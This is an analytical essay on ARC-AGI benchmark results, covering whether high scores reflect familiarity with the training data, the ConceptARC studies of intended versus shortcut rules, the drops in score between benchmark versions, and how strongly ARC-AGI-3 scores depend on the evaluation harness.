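Some of the drop may have a cause other than familiarity with ARC. Language models are trained on vast numbers of tables and matrices of digits outside ARC, so they may handle grids of odd symbols less well. Land compared nine ways of writing the same grids, with the task accurately described each time, and found that a poor choice lowered performance by roughly 10%, while some compact formats did much worse. Shuffling the digits would be a cleaner test, since it breaks ARC's colour code but keeps the kind of text that models were trained on.

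Re-encoding a task, for example by shuffling its colours, can show that a model depends on the surface format, but not how many of the underlying rules are familiar to it. A system like NVARC trains on colour permutations, so a shuffled task resembles its training data, and it would pass whether it had learned to reason or had trained on every rule in the set.

### Freshly written tasks

New puzzles by new authors are a better test of whether high scores come from familiarity with the dataset, because no model can have trained on them. In PotARCin, Beger, Yi and Mitchell wrote 50 tasks by hand. They gave five models five tests of each rule, such as writing it as a program, repairing a wrong pair or working backwards from an output. The models passed all five tests for 21% to 58% of the rules in the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, but for only 1% to 8% of the rules in the new tasks.

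The fall looks dramatic partly because the measure requires passing all five tests. If the tests were independent and equally hard, a fall from 58% to 8% on all five would mean a fall from about 90% to about 60% on each, which is still large. But the new tasks are also harder, somewhere between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 by the team's estimate, and the comparison is with the easiest and most public tasks. The only human check was that at least one of two or three team members could solve each task. Without human scores on both sets, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from novelty and how much from difficulty.

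Claude Opus 5.5 solves 98.5% of the 50 secret rules in Continual-ARC, the same share as it solves of the public tasks, so it seems to gain nothing from the public tasks being public. But Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote the secret rules. Although they appear in no training set, they may be the sort of rule that this model solves easily.

### Is reasoning bound to knowledge?

The concern about overfitting is tied to a broader claim about how current AI works. In its 2025 analysis, ARC Prize says that reasoning systems can reliably automate a kind of task if the underlying model has enough *knowledge coverage* of the domain and the task gives a signal that shows whether an answer is right. Static ARC tasks give such a signal, because a solver can check a rule against the demonstrations. High scores would then mean that models now have enough knowledge coverage of ARC as well. Human reasoning, on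 this view, is not tied to knowledge in the same way.

The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 provide some direct evidence for the claim. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that explained an unfamiliar mechanism as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or another familiar game, chose moves to suit that game, and failed.

People also bring a lifetime of learned concepts to ARC, so the contrast between them and models is overdrawn. According to the theory behind the benchmark, people need Core Knowledge to solve it, and the one person who solved ARCANA's Kepler task also needed a law of physics. People, too, mistake new games for old ones. The difference between people and models seems to be one of degree, in how much related material a solver needs and how close that material has to be to the task.

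Hidden tasks also have new rules, so a model can't pass by recalling one from the public evaluation set. It has to work out from a few examples which familiar parts are involved and how they fit together. Chollet and colleagues accept this, crediting reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence" and with adapting to tasks somewhat removed from what they know.

The disagreement is about how far the test tasks are from the training data, and nobody has a good way to measure that distance. This makes the coverage claim hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any failure on a new kind of task to missing coverage and any success to existing coverage. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games in ARC Prize's standard set-up. A supporter of the claim can say that the developers had by then covered this kind of game, and a critic can say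 that the model had become better at handling new ones. Telling which is right would require knowing what was in the training data.

### What the offline results leave open

In the offline contest of 2026, four teams passed 85% on tasks that never leave the organisers' machines, and ARC Prize waited until the end to rank the teams on those tasks. The teams can't have used stored answers to the private tasks, and a leak of the semi-private tasks through a commercial interface would not have helped them much. Their scores therefore can't be explained by contamination in the strict sense, or by picking the best of several leaderboard runs.

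Holding out the test tasks doesn't keep close relatives of them out of the training data. Entrants may train on the public tasks and any synthetic ones, and they start from open models whose training data the developers don't have to disclose. Tuning to the format is documented in Frieder's entry, which used reinforcement learning on records of the agent at work.

Frieder's entry and Nguyen and Trinh's both started from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but Frieder's scored 87.22% and Nguyen and Trinh's scored 56.67% on the same semi-private tasks. Both entries inherited whatever ARC material was in the model's pretraining data. The 30-point gap came from what the teams did afterwards, so a model's prior familiarity with ARC can't by itself produce the top scores.

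Training on internet data may still be necessary for high scores. Systems that never trained on it do much worse on ARC-AGI-2. The vision network in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), by Keya Hu and colleagues, was trained only on ARC data and scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's symbolic program and the 2026 network with 76 million parameters scored 13.33% and 35.69%, respectively.

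Pretrained models and the agents built on them have added roughly the difference between that score and 91.25%. Part of that gain surely comes from general skill, especially at writing and debugging programs, and part may come from having seen thousands of grid puzzles in training. To separate the two, someone would have to train a version of a large model with such puzzles filtered out of its data, then run the same agent on that version and the original.

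## Which rules systems infer when they answer correctly

Outsiders can ask a commercial model which rule it used, even though they can't inspect its training data. ARC scores reflect only whether each grid is right, and a solver can produce the right grid using a rule the puzzle's author didn't intend.

### Many rules, one grid

As the quarter-turn task showed, the demonstrations always leave more than one possible rule. If a solver gets the test grid right, its rule agrees with the task author's on that grid but may differ on others. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the solver may have inferred the wrong rule or made a mistake applying the right one.

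Sometimes a person could defend either of two answers. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* shows a task in which blue lines extend across the grid and a red box turns blue. The rule could be that a box changes only if a line goes through it, or that it changes whenever a line touches it. The paper's network used its two attempts to submit one grid for each reading.

Puzzle designers settle such cases with a *simplicity assumption*: the intended rule is the simplest one that fits, when described in terms of things like objects, shapes and small numbers. *ARCANA* states explicitly that the correct rule is the one most natural to people and requiring the least mental effort. *On the Measure of Intelligence* suggests that a solver rank the programs that fit, either by simplicity or by a measure of likelihood learned from the solutions to earlier tasks.

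This ambiguity probably lowers systems' scores only slightly. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026), a language model wrote several programs for each of the 400 public evaluation tasks. Picking programs by how well they reproduced the demonstrations gave about 95% of the score that a perfect choice would have given. So when one of the programs was right, this method usually picked it.

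Such a program may still not capture the author's idea. As with the human scores, a solver can score well (performance) without the ability behind the score (competence), or have the ability and still score poorly.

### ConceptARC

In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the ARC format, because they thought single tasks reveal too little about competence. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* gives the example of an ARC task that involves counting. A system may solve it with some other strategy, so one success doesn't show that the system can count. Success on many different counting tasks would be much better evidence.

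ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "order", with ten tasks for each, all written by hand. Every task has three test inputs, for a total of 480. The tasks for a single concept differ a lot. For sameness, one rule keeps only the objects with the same shape, another keeps only the lines running in the same direction, and a third compares two halves of the grid.

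The tasks are meant to be easy for people. The 415 participants had three attempts at each input, and their average accuracy ranged from 83% (order) to 97% (cleaning up a noisy picture) across concepts. Anyone who solved an input then had to describe the solution in words.

### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) later used those descriptions as its human comparison. The team gave all 480 ConceptARC inputs to three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and required each model to return the rule in plain English and the output grid.

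The team then sorted the rules by hand into three classes:

- **Correct-intended:** the rule fits the demonstrations and uses the idea that the task's author had in mind.
- **Correct-unintended:** the rule fits the demonstrations by some other regularity.
- **Incorrect:** the rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

One person classified each rule and a second reviewed it. To check how subjective the classification was, four people independently classified the same 192 rules. On average, two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules, which is decent but leaves about one rule in seven open to dispute.

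All three classes appeared on a single task, in which the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. The small invented example below shows the grids in digits, as the models received them, with dots in place of 0, the background.

```
Pair 1             Pair 2             Test      By          By size,

position    then code
1 1 .    . . .     4 . .    . . .     6 6 .     . . .       6 6 .
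. . .    . . .     . . .    . . .     . . .     . . .       . . .
8 8 .  > 8 8 .     2 2 .  > 2 2 .     2 2 .     2 2 .       . . .
. . .    . . .     . . .    . . .     . . .     . . .       . . .
3 3 .    . . .     7 . .    . . .     3 3 .     . . .       . . .
```

Claude wrote that the topmost and bottommost coloured regions should be removed, which is the intended rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes from smallest to largest, break ties by colour code, and remove the first two. In Pair 1 of the miniature, the three shapes are the same size, so this rule orders them by colour code and removes shapes 1 and 3. In Pair 2, it removes the two single cells, which are the smallest shapes. Both results are correct. On the test input, however, it removes shapes 2 and 3 and keeps the top shape, whereas the intended rule keeps the middle one. On the real task, Gemini's rule also fitted every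 demonstration, but its output grid was wrong.

o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes. In the miniature, this works for Pair 2 but would empty the grid in Pair 1, where all the shapes are equally small. The team classed o3's rule as incorrect because it failed on one of the real demonstrations in some such way.

A person looking at coloured squares could hardly find Gemini's rule, because blue doesn't come before red in any obvious order. The order exists only in the digits that stand for the colours, which ARC's designers meant to be arbitrary labels.

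An unintended rule can also go unnoticed. In another task, the input is a row of colours and the output is the middle one. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. For the row 3 5 8, this gives 5, which is in the middle. For 8 3 5, it also gives 5, although 3 is in the middle. Claude's rule gave the right grid on the real test input, so an ordinary ARC score would have counted it as a success.

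### How often the models found the intended rule

The table gives the share of test inputs that each model got right in one attempt, at a medium reasoning setting:

| | Digits | Digits, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | | | 73.0% | |

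o3 scored slightly higher than people when the grids were given as digits, but the human figure counts first attempts only. With three attempts, people averaged about 91%. Claude would have scored 72.5% instead of 60.2% if the team had accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

The team classified the rules of all three models in the setting with digits and Python. These are the rules behind the correct grids:

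| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was unintended or didn't fit. The figure for people is about 7%, or 9% if unclear descriptions are excluded. The human figure is the weakest part of this comparison because nearly a fifth of the descriptions were missing or too vague to classify. If all of those reflected an unintended rule, people would look no better than o3. That seems unlikely, since people can easily understand a rule and still describe it badly.

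Multiplying the figures in the two tables gives the share of all inputs that a solver got right by the intended rule. For o3 it is 55%. For people it is at least 54%, and 67% if the unclear descriptions were like the rest. By this measure, o3 probably trails people by about 12 points instead of leading them slightly.

Claude's accuracy was 20 points below o3's, but both models stated the intended rule on about 57% of inputs, counting those where their grids were wrong. Claude often stated the right rule but produced a faulty grid. Comparing the models by accuracy alone would therefore make o3 look much better at finding the rules than it was.

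Beger, Mitchell and colleagues describe several kinds of shortcut in the unintended rules:

| Concept | What the author had in mind | What the model's rule used |
|---|---|---|
| Above and below | Which colour is out of place | Which colour has the larger code |
| Top and bottom in a stack | Which shape lies underneath the others | Which colour fills the smallest share of the box around it |
| Clean up | Removing noise around large objects | The majority colour among each cell's four neighbours |
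| Horizontal and vertical | Which way a shape runs | Whether the grid already contains a cyan cell |

The last of these shows that a correct answer can be weak evidence that a system inferred the intended rule. The demonstrations suggest only two possible outputs, a cyan line at the top or a cyan line on the right, so a rule that chooses between them for a bad reason is right about half the time.

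Unintended rules were most common for the concept of shapes stacked on top of each other, where they made up 71% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations given as digits, compared with an average of about 30% over all concepts. In their rules, the models also mentioned cells, rows and neighbours much more often than people did, and shapes and objects less often. This is roughly what one would expect from solvers that read a grid as rows of numbers.

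### Does the stated rule match what the model did?

The analysis depends on the rules the models stated, but a model's explanation may not describe how it found its answer. The team therefore checked whether each rule would produce the grid that came with it. When the models received digits, the rule produced the grid in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude, including cases where the grid was wrong.

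This rules out the possibility that the explanations had nothing to do with the answers. It is weaker evidence about what happened inside the model, which might have found the grid in another way and then written a rule to match. But that would not easily explain the cases where Gemini's odd rule led to an odd wrong grid, because without the rule the model would have been unlikely to produce that grid.

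The models' rules also varied from run to run. The team ran each model three times on 48 of the inputs, and a model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54% to 56% of them, although the overall percentages barely changed. In any one run with digits, o3 stated the intended rule for between 48% and 57% of the 480 inputs, but it did so at least once, across its runs in different settings, for 86% of them. This suggests that when o3 missed the intended rule, the cause was partly how it chose among rules, and less a lack of the concepts.

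### Pictures instead of digits

The models' accuracy fell sharply when they received pictures, as people had. Access to Python raised o3's accuracy to 29.2%, apparently because o3 could use image-processing software to read the grid.

With pictures and Python, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. The rates were 40.0% of inputs and 29.2% of grids for o3, 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, placed an object one cell off or confused two colours. The team found such visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

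Accuracy therefore overstated how often the models had understood the task when they received digits and understated it when they received pictures. Pictures still made the rule harder to find, since o3 stated the intended rule more often when it received digits (57% of inputs).

The difference in format also complicates the comparison with people, who saw only pictures. A person working from rows of digits might well notice that the larger number always wins, but nobody has tested this. Some of the models' shortcuts may therefore come from the digit format. Even if they do, the usual interpretation of ARC scores would still be in doubt, because most of those scores also come from puzzles presented as digits.

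### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

A defender of the models can object that the solver has only the demonstrations, so a rule that fits all of them does what the task asked, and a task author who wanted something else should have added another pair. The team partly agrees. It writes that it doesn't regard correct-unintended rules as incorrect, but it objects to inferring humanlike abstraction from the score.

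Some unintended rules seem harmless. One ARCANA task is based on Kepler's second law, but a solver can complete it by noticing that the number of purple cells stays the same, without thinking of planets. The benchmark's designers acknowledge this, and it would be strange to mark that solver down.

The models' rules don't clearly violate the simplicity assumption either, because how simple a rule is depends on the vocabulary used to describe it, as in program searches for the shortest description. In a vocabulary of shapes and positions, "remove the top and bottom objects" is short and Gemini's rule is long. In a vocabulary of numbers, Gemini's rule, "sort and drop the first two", is also short. Gemini may have followed the simplicity assumption but used the wrong vocabulary.

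But the unintended rules often failed on the test input of the same task. By a rough calculation from the published shares, o3's grid was right 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the demonstrations. Gemini's figures are almost the same, at 95% and 54%. Claude's are lower, at 77% and 36%, partly because of its formatting problems. Some of the gap between intended and unintended rules probably arises because harder tasks produce both more shortcuts and more wrong grids.

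The defender can answer that this is circular, since the task author's rule also decides which grid is correct. That objection is fair for tasks like the one with the red box, where both readings make sense, but it is weaker for rules that use the order of the colour codes. If someone renumbers the colours consistently throughout a task, a person sees the same kind of puzzle, but Gemini's rule removes different shapes. A rule whose answer depends on arbitrary labels isn't a rule about the picture, whatever the author wanted.

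The team tried something close to this with a newer model, GPT-5.2, in the experiment from the previous section that replaced digits with symbols. On ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, the model scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols such as "!" and "?". Symbols have no obvious order, so shortcuts that rely on one code being larger than another stop working, which could explain part of the drop of about 14 points.

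Other inferred rules are closer to the intended one. For a task about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touched background connected to the edge of the grid. The team classed this as unintended, but a programmer might define "outside" in much the same way. The two rules differ only on some inputs, such as a solid 3-by-3 magenta block outside the container, where Gemini's rule would erase the rim and leave the middle cell.

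### Ten inputs for every rule

Classifying rules by hand is slow, and people can disagree about the classifications. Testing a solver on more inputs is an easier way to find out whether it has the right rule, because a shortcut that works on one input may fail on the next.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces a generator that builds tasks from three parts. A *layout* specifies which objects the grid contains and where they are, a *selector* picks some of them, and an *action* changes the selected objects. For example, "Make every object inside the rectangle green" combines a layout containing a rectangle, a selector for the objects inside it, and a recolouring action. A similar layout with a selector for objects above a reference object gives a task about above and below.

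The resulting dataset, ConceptARC-100, came out in November 2026 and has 100 new tasks for each of the 16 concepts. Each of the 1,600 tasks has three demonstrations and ten test inputs. The team checked every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous demonstrations. An independent annotator then guessed the intended concept correctly for 96.75% of the tasks.

The team tested eight models with public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test inputs right. It solved at least one input in 93.21% of tasks, but all ten inputs in only 23.17%.

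These figures can be compared with two extremes. If Qwen had a 63.48% chance of solving each input, independently of the other inputs in the task, it would get all ten right in 0.6348^10 of the tasks, or about 1%. If it instead either inferred a task's rule and applied it without error or got every input wrong, it would get all ten right in 63.48% of tasks.

| | No input right | Some right | All ten right |
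|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | under 0.01% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Right rule or no idea | 36.5% | 0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.8% | 70.0% | 23.2% |

The model solved all ten inputs for a task about 22 times as often as it would if its errors were independent. Its successes therefore cluster by task, as expected if it sometimes finds the rule and then applies it reliably. They could also cluster because some tasks are easier, with small grids and little to copy.

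But in 70% of the tasks the model got some inputs right and others wrong, averaging 5.8 out of ten. This could happen in at least three ways. The model may have used a shortcut that agrees with the real rule on about half of the inputs, as o3's and Gemini's unintended rules did. It may have had the right rule and made copying errors. Or it may have found the right rule for some inputs and a different one for others, since each response contains only one grid and the model apparently had to work out the rule again each time. The scores alone can't show which happened, and the team didn't ask for the rules.

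Faulty tasks could also account for some of the failures. In 68.88% of the tasks, each of the ten inputs was solved by at least one model, so at least those tasks are solvable. The other 31% each contain at least one input that no model solved. The team reviewed those tasks by hand too, but it reports no human scores, so it is hard to say how well people would do on ten inputs in a row.

One experiment suggests that three demonstrations are too few for some solvers to identify the intended rule. The network from "ARC Is a Vision Problem!" was trained from scratch on the demonstrations of the 1,600 tasks. With three demonstrations per task, it got 17.59% of the test inputs right and fully solved 2% of the tasks. With 24 per task, the same design got 77.4% right and fully solved 58.3%. The extra demonstrations presumably ruled out many of the partial rules that fit three pairs. They matter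 more for a small network with no other training than for a language model, which has already learned something about the rules people tend to write.

The models had the most trouble with concepts that involve comparing things. Qwen got 83% of inputs right in the group about centres, but 40% for order, 36% for same and different, and 33% for counting. On the original ConceptARC, counting was one of o3's better concepts, at 80% against 61% for people. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the format may explain the difference, because the original tasks usually show the count as a separate bar, whereas the new ones often paint it as stripes over the existing picture. If so, a high score on "counting" partly reflects how easy it is to write down the answer.

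### What the networks represent

Researchers can also look inside a model whose weights are public. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen's internal activity just after it processed the last demonstration. They compared the activity for a reference task with the activity for two other tasks, one with the same action and one with a different action, and checked which was closer. If the activity carried no information about the action, the task with the same action would be closer half the time.

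In the early layers, tasks with similar layouts lay close together. In deeper layers, closeness depended most on the action. The task with the same action was closer in up to 73.4% of comparisons, against 64.5% for the same concept, 62.5% for the same layout and 57.7% for the same selector at the same layer. Tasks in which something moves, for example, often lay close together even when they belonged to different concepts. When the team controlled for visual similarity by comparing only tasks that looked alike, the figure for actions fell by less than two points.

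So the model has something like a general notion of moving, recolouring or removing that it applies to very different puzzles. This gives some support to the view that such systems learn reusable operations. The weak result for selectors may be related to the shortcuts in the earlier study. When Gemini sorted shapes by size and colour code, it was right to remove two shapes but chose them in the wrong way. Several other unintended rules also combined the right action with the wrong selector. This connection is speculative, though, since the two studies used different models, and a selector may be harder to detect in a network's activity than an action. Mondorf and colleagues also point out that their evidence is correlational, because they haven't shown that the model uses this structure when it solves a task.

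A network can even solve tasks when its stored representation of each task holds hardly any usable information about the rule. The vision network represents each task as a list of 512 numbers, which it normally adjusts along with its 18 million weights when it trains on a new task's demonstrations. In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) gave the trained network copies of tasks it had already learned. If the list encodes the rule, the new list for a task should resemble the old one. But the old list was among the five closest to the new one in only 6.5% of cases, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. Filling the list with random numbers or zeros and keeping it fixed barely lowered the network's accuracy.

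Deliège and colleagues then froze the network and adjusted only the list, and the old list was among the five closest in 86% of cases. In a separate test with 15 known rules, a simple classifier identified the correct rule from the new lists every time, compared with 11% of the time under the usual procedure. Adjusting only the list solved 17% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. Two ways of training the same network can therefore produce similar scores but differ greatly in whether the network holds an identifiable rule. Even with the better procedure, the lists handled new rules that lay between those in training but not rules beyond them.

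### Newer models

The models in these studies are far from the current best. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 close behind. Neither ConceptARC study collected rules from these newer models.

The newest models' scores put a rough limit on how much they can depend on unintended rules. o3 stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations for about 28% of the ConceptARC inputs, and its grid was wrong in 45% of those cases. If unintended rules failed as often for GPT-6.2, they could account for at most about 3% of its answers on ARC-AGI-1 and 9% on ARC-AGI-2, because a higher share would produce more errors than it makes. The real limit is looser, because ARC Prize allows two attempts and a second rule can make up for a bad first one. A stronger model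 may also find unintended rules that fail less often. Still, it would be surprising if a quarter of GPT-6.2's correct answers came from unintended rules, as o3's did.

PotARCin is the closest thing to a direct test of which rule a system inferred, with five tests of each rule. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini and Claude did about equally well on the ordinary ARC question, but Gemini passed all five tests on 58% of the public tasks and Claude on 38%.

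In one of the five tests, the model wrote the rule as a program, which Beger and colleagues compared with its other answers. They looked at cases where the program was correct but the model failed another test on the same rule, such as judging whether a pair of grids follows it. If the model had simply misunderstood the rule, its wrong answer should have agreed with its own program, but it did so in only 21% of cases. The team takes this as a sign that models can write a rule correctly and still fail to apply it.

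That is a little strong, because each test took place in a new conversation. The model couldn't see its own program and had to infer the rule again from the demonstrations, so it may have inferred a different one. The finding is consistent with o3's unstable rules on ConceptARC. In both studies, a model that had found the right rule once did not reliably find it again.

The models also had trouble distinguishing a rule from similar but incorrect ones. For 50 newly written tasks, the team collected plausible wrong pairs, some from people who had misunderstood the task and others designed by the task's author. GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of these as correct, Gemini 60% and Claude 65%. The team says it labeled pairs relative to the intended rule, so a few of them may follow another rule that also fits the demonstrations. The same models rejected most of the wrong pairs that a program had made by damaging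 a correct solution, so they were much better at noticing a broken grid than one that followed a slightly different rule.

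## Whether success carries over to new versions of the test

In PotARCin, models that had found a rule often failed when the same rule was tested with a different kind of question. ARC's organisers have done a similar test on a larger scale by changing the whole benchmark twice. A system with a general ability to find and combine rules should cope with a new version that people can still solve. Scores fell sharply after both changes and then recovered, and researchers disagree about what the falls show.

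### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 82 approaches as of February 2026, grouped into systems that search for programs, neural networks, and mixtures of the two. It reported that scores in every group fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. Because designs this different are unlikely to share a bug, Vahdati and colleagues concluded that the approaches share a fundamental limit in compositional generalization, the ability to combine known rules in new ways.

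That factor is hard to find in the scores of individual systems. The best contest entries scored 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, a factor of 2.3, but those were different systems from different teams. The Decoder reported that the ARChitects' 2024 system fell from 53.5% to 3% when the organisers ran it on ARC-AGI-2, a factor of 18. The survey's own abstract gives scores of 93.0% and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of only 1.4.

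Both the large and the small drops in score roughly fit the rule that solving an ARC-AGI-2 task is like solving five ARC-AGI-1 tasks in a row, where one mistake makes the answer wrong. By this rule, a system that solves 90% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks would solve 0.9^5, or 59%, of ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fall | ARC-AGI-2 score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARChitects, 2024 | 53.5% | 3% | 18× | 4% |
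| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% | 3.1× | 22% |
| Inkling Small | 84.0% | 40.1% | 2.1× | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 1.4× | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 1.1× | 88% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 1.03× | 93% |

ARC Prize's results list gives both scores for 37 models from June to November 2026, and the rule predicts the ARC-AGI-2 score to within eight points for 34 of them. The largest errors are for Grok 4.6, which scored 16 points above the prediction, and Kimi K3, which scored 15 points below it. The number five comes from fitting these scores, so it doesn't show that the tasks have five steps, and other steep curves would fit too.

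This supports the survey in part. ARC-AGI-2 does seem to require longer chains of correct steps, and systems that were unreliable on short chains did very badly on long ones. But the survey's word "fundamental" looks wrong. If systems had a real limit on combining steps, ARC-AGI-2 scores would have stalled at some point while ARC-AGI-1 scores kept rising, and that didn't happen. It's still possible that more practice on ARC-like puzzles raised both scores.

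Vahdati and colleagues argue that commercial models narrowed the gap only by spending orders of magnitude more, while the best offline entries stayed at 16% to 24%. Their own figures for Gemini 3 Deep Think don't support the claim about spending. The model cost $7.17 per task on ARC-AGI-1 and $13.62, less than twice as much, on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where it scored 84.6%. The offline entries caught up by December 2026, when the best of them passed 91%.

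### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In the first two versions, the solver gets all the evidence at once, but in ARC-AGI-3 it has to gather the evidence by playing games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and on each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move, or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

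No one tells the player the rules or the goal. In an invented example, pressing one key moves a red square up. Pressing another seems to do nothing, until the player notices that a wall on the far side of the grid has changed colour. After a few more tries, the player works out that the square can pass through walls of its own colour and guesses that the aim is to reach the far corner. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that such games require: exploring, modelling how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning.

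The score measures *action efficiency*, which compares the number of moves a system needs on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. Only moves count, not thinking. A system that needs 80 moves where the baseline is 40 loses credit, and one that never finishes the level gets none. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game in no more moves than the baseline.

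That baseline is well above what a typical person scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The claim that people solve 100% of the games means that each game has been solved by some people, much as it does for ARC-AGI-2.

### From under 1% to 81% in about eight months

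These are the best scores on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's standard harness:

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

(The survey gives 13% for ARC-AGI-3, but that score comes from a preview with six games in 2025, so the drop to 0.5% doesn't mean that systems got worse.)

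The spring scores are not strictly comparable with the later ones. Around the time Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5%, ARC Prize rewrote the standard prompt to invite models to carry notes from move to move, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Most of the rise in scores came after that change.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder reported that it translated tasks into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do. GPT-6 Astra went further, writing the mechanics of a game as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

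Offline systems did nearly as well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, after coming second on ARC-AGI-2. Fields Model, the overall winner on ARC-AGI-2, came second on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard with the same base model and agent software that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2, and trained no weights on the test games. This is some evidence that a general coding agent carries over from one version to the next, although Frieder built a separate pipeline for each contest and trained on records of earlier agent runs.

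### How much depends on the harness

When OpenAI's researchers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score, they found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes about them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 frames.

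In the invented game above, a player who forgets what the second key does has to use a move pressing it again to find out. A harness that makes a model forget therefore lowers its score in two ways, because the model plans worse and also uses moves to repeat experiments.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning, and the other, *compaction*, summarises old history instead of deleting it. With both on, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, and it reports only their combined effect, so it isn't clear which setting mattered more.

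Other researchers got much further with the same model on the same games:

| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema, which has the model write each game as a program | 95.35% |
| A coding agent that checks its program against past moves | about 99% |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a harness in which the model writes a program that imitates the game, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan without making moves in the real game. Their score is a little inflated because they reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

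The last row comes from *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), which compared four versions of a coding agent to see which parts mattered. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, even the simplest version finished every level, in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. That version was only required to keep a written description of the game, though it could run code at any time. The more elaborate parts therefore weren't necessary, at least for this model on these games.

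Those games had been public since March, and GPT-5.6 came out in July, so the model may have been trained on them. That could have inflated all four scores in the table, but it can't easily explain the differences between them, since the model was the same throughout.

Scores on the hidden games also depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize now reports scores under two conditions. In the standard one, a model can keep only the notes it writes. In the other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, the developer's software preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

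| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
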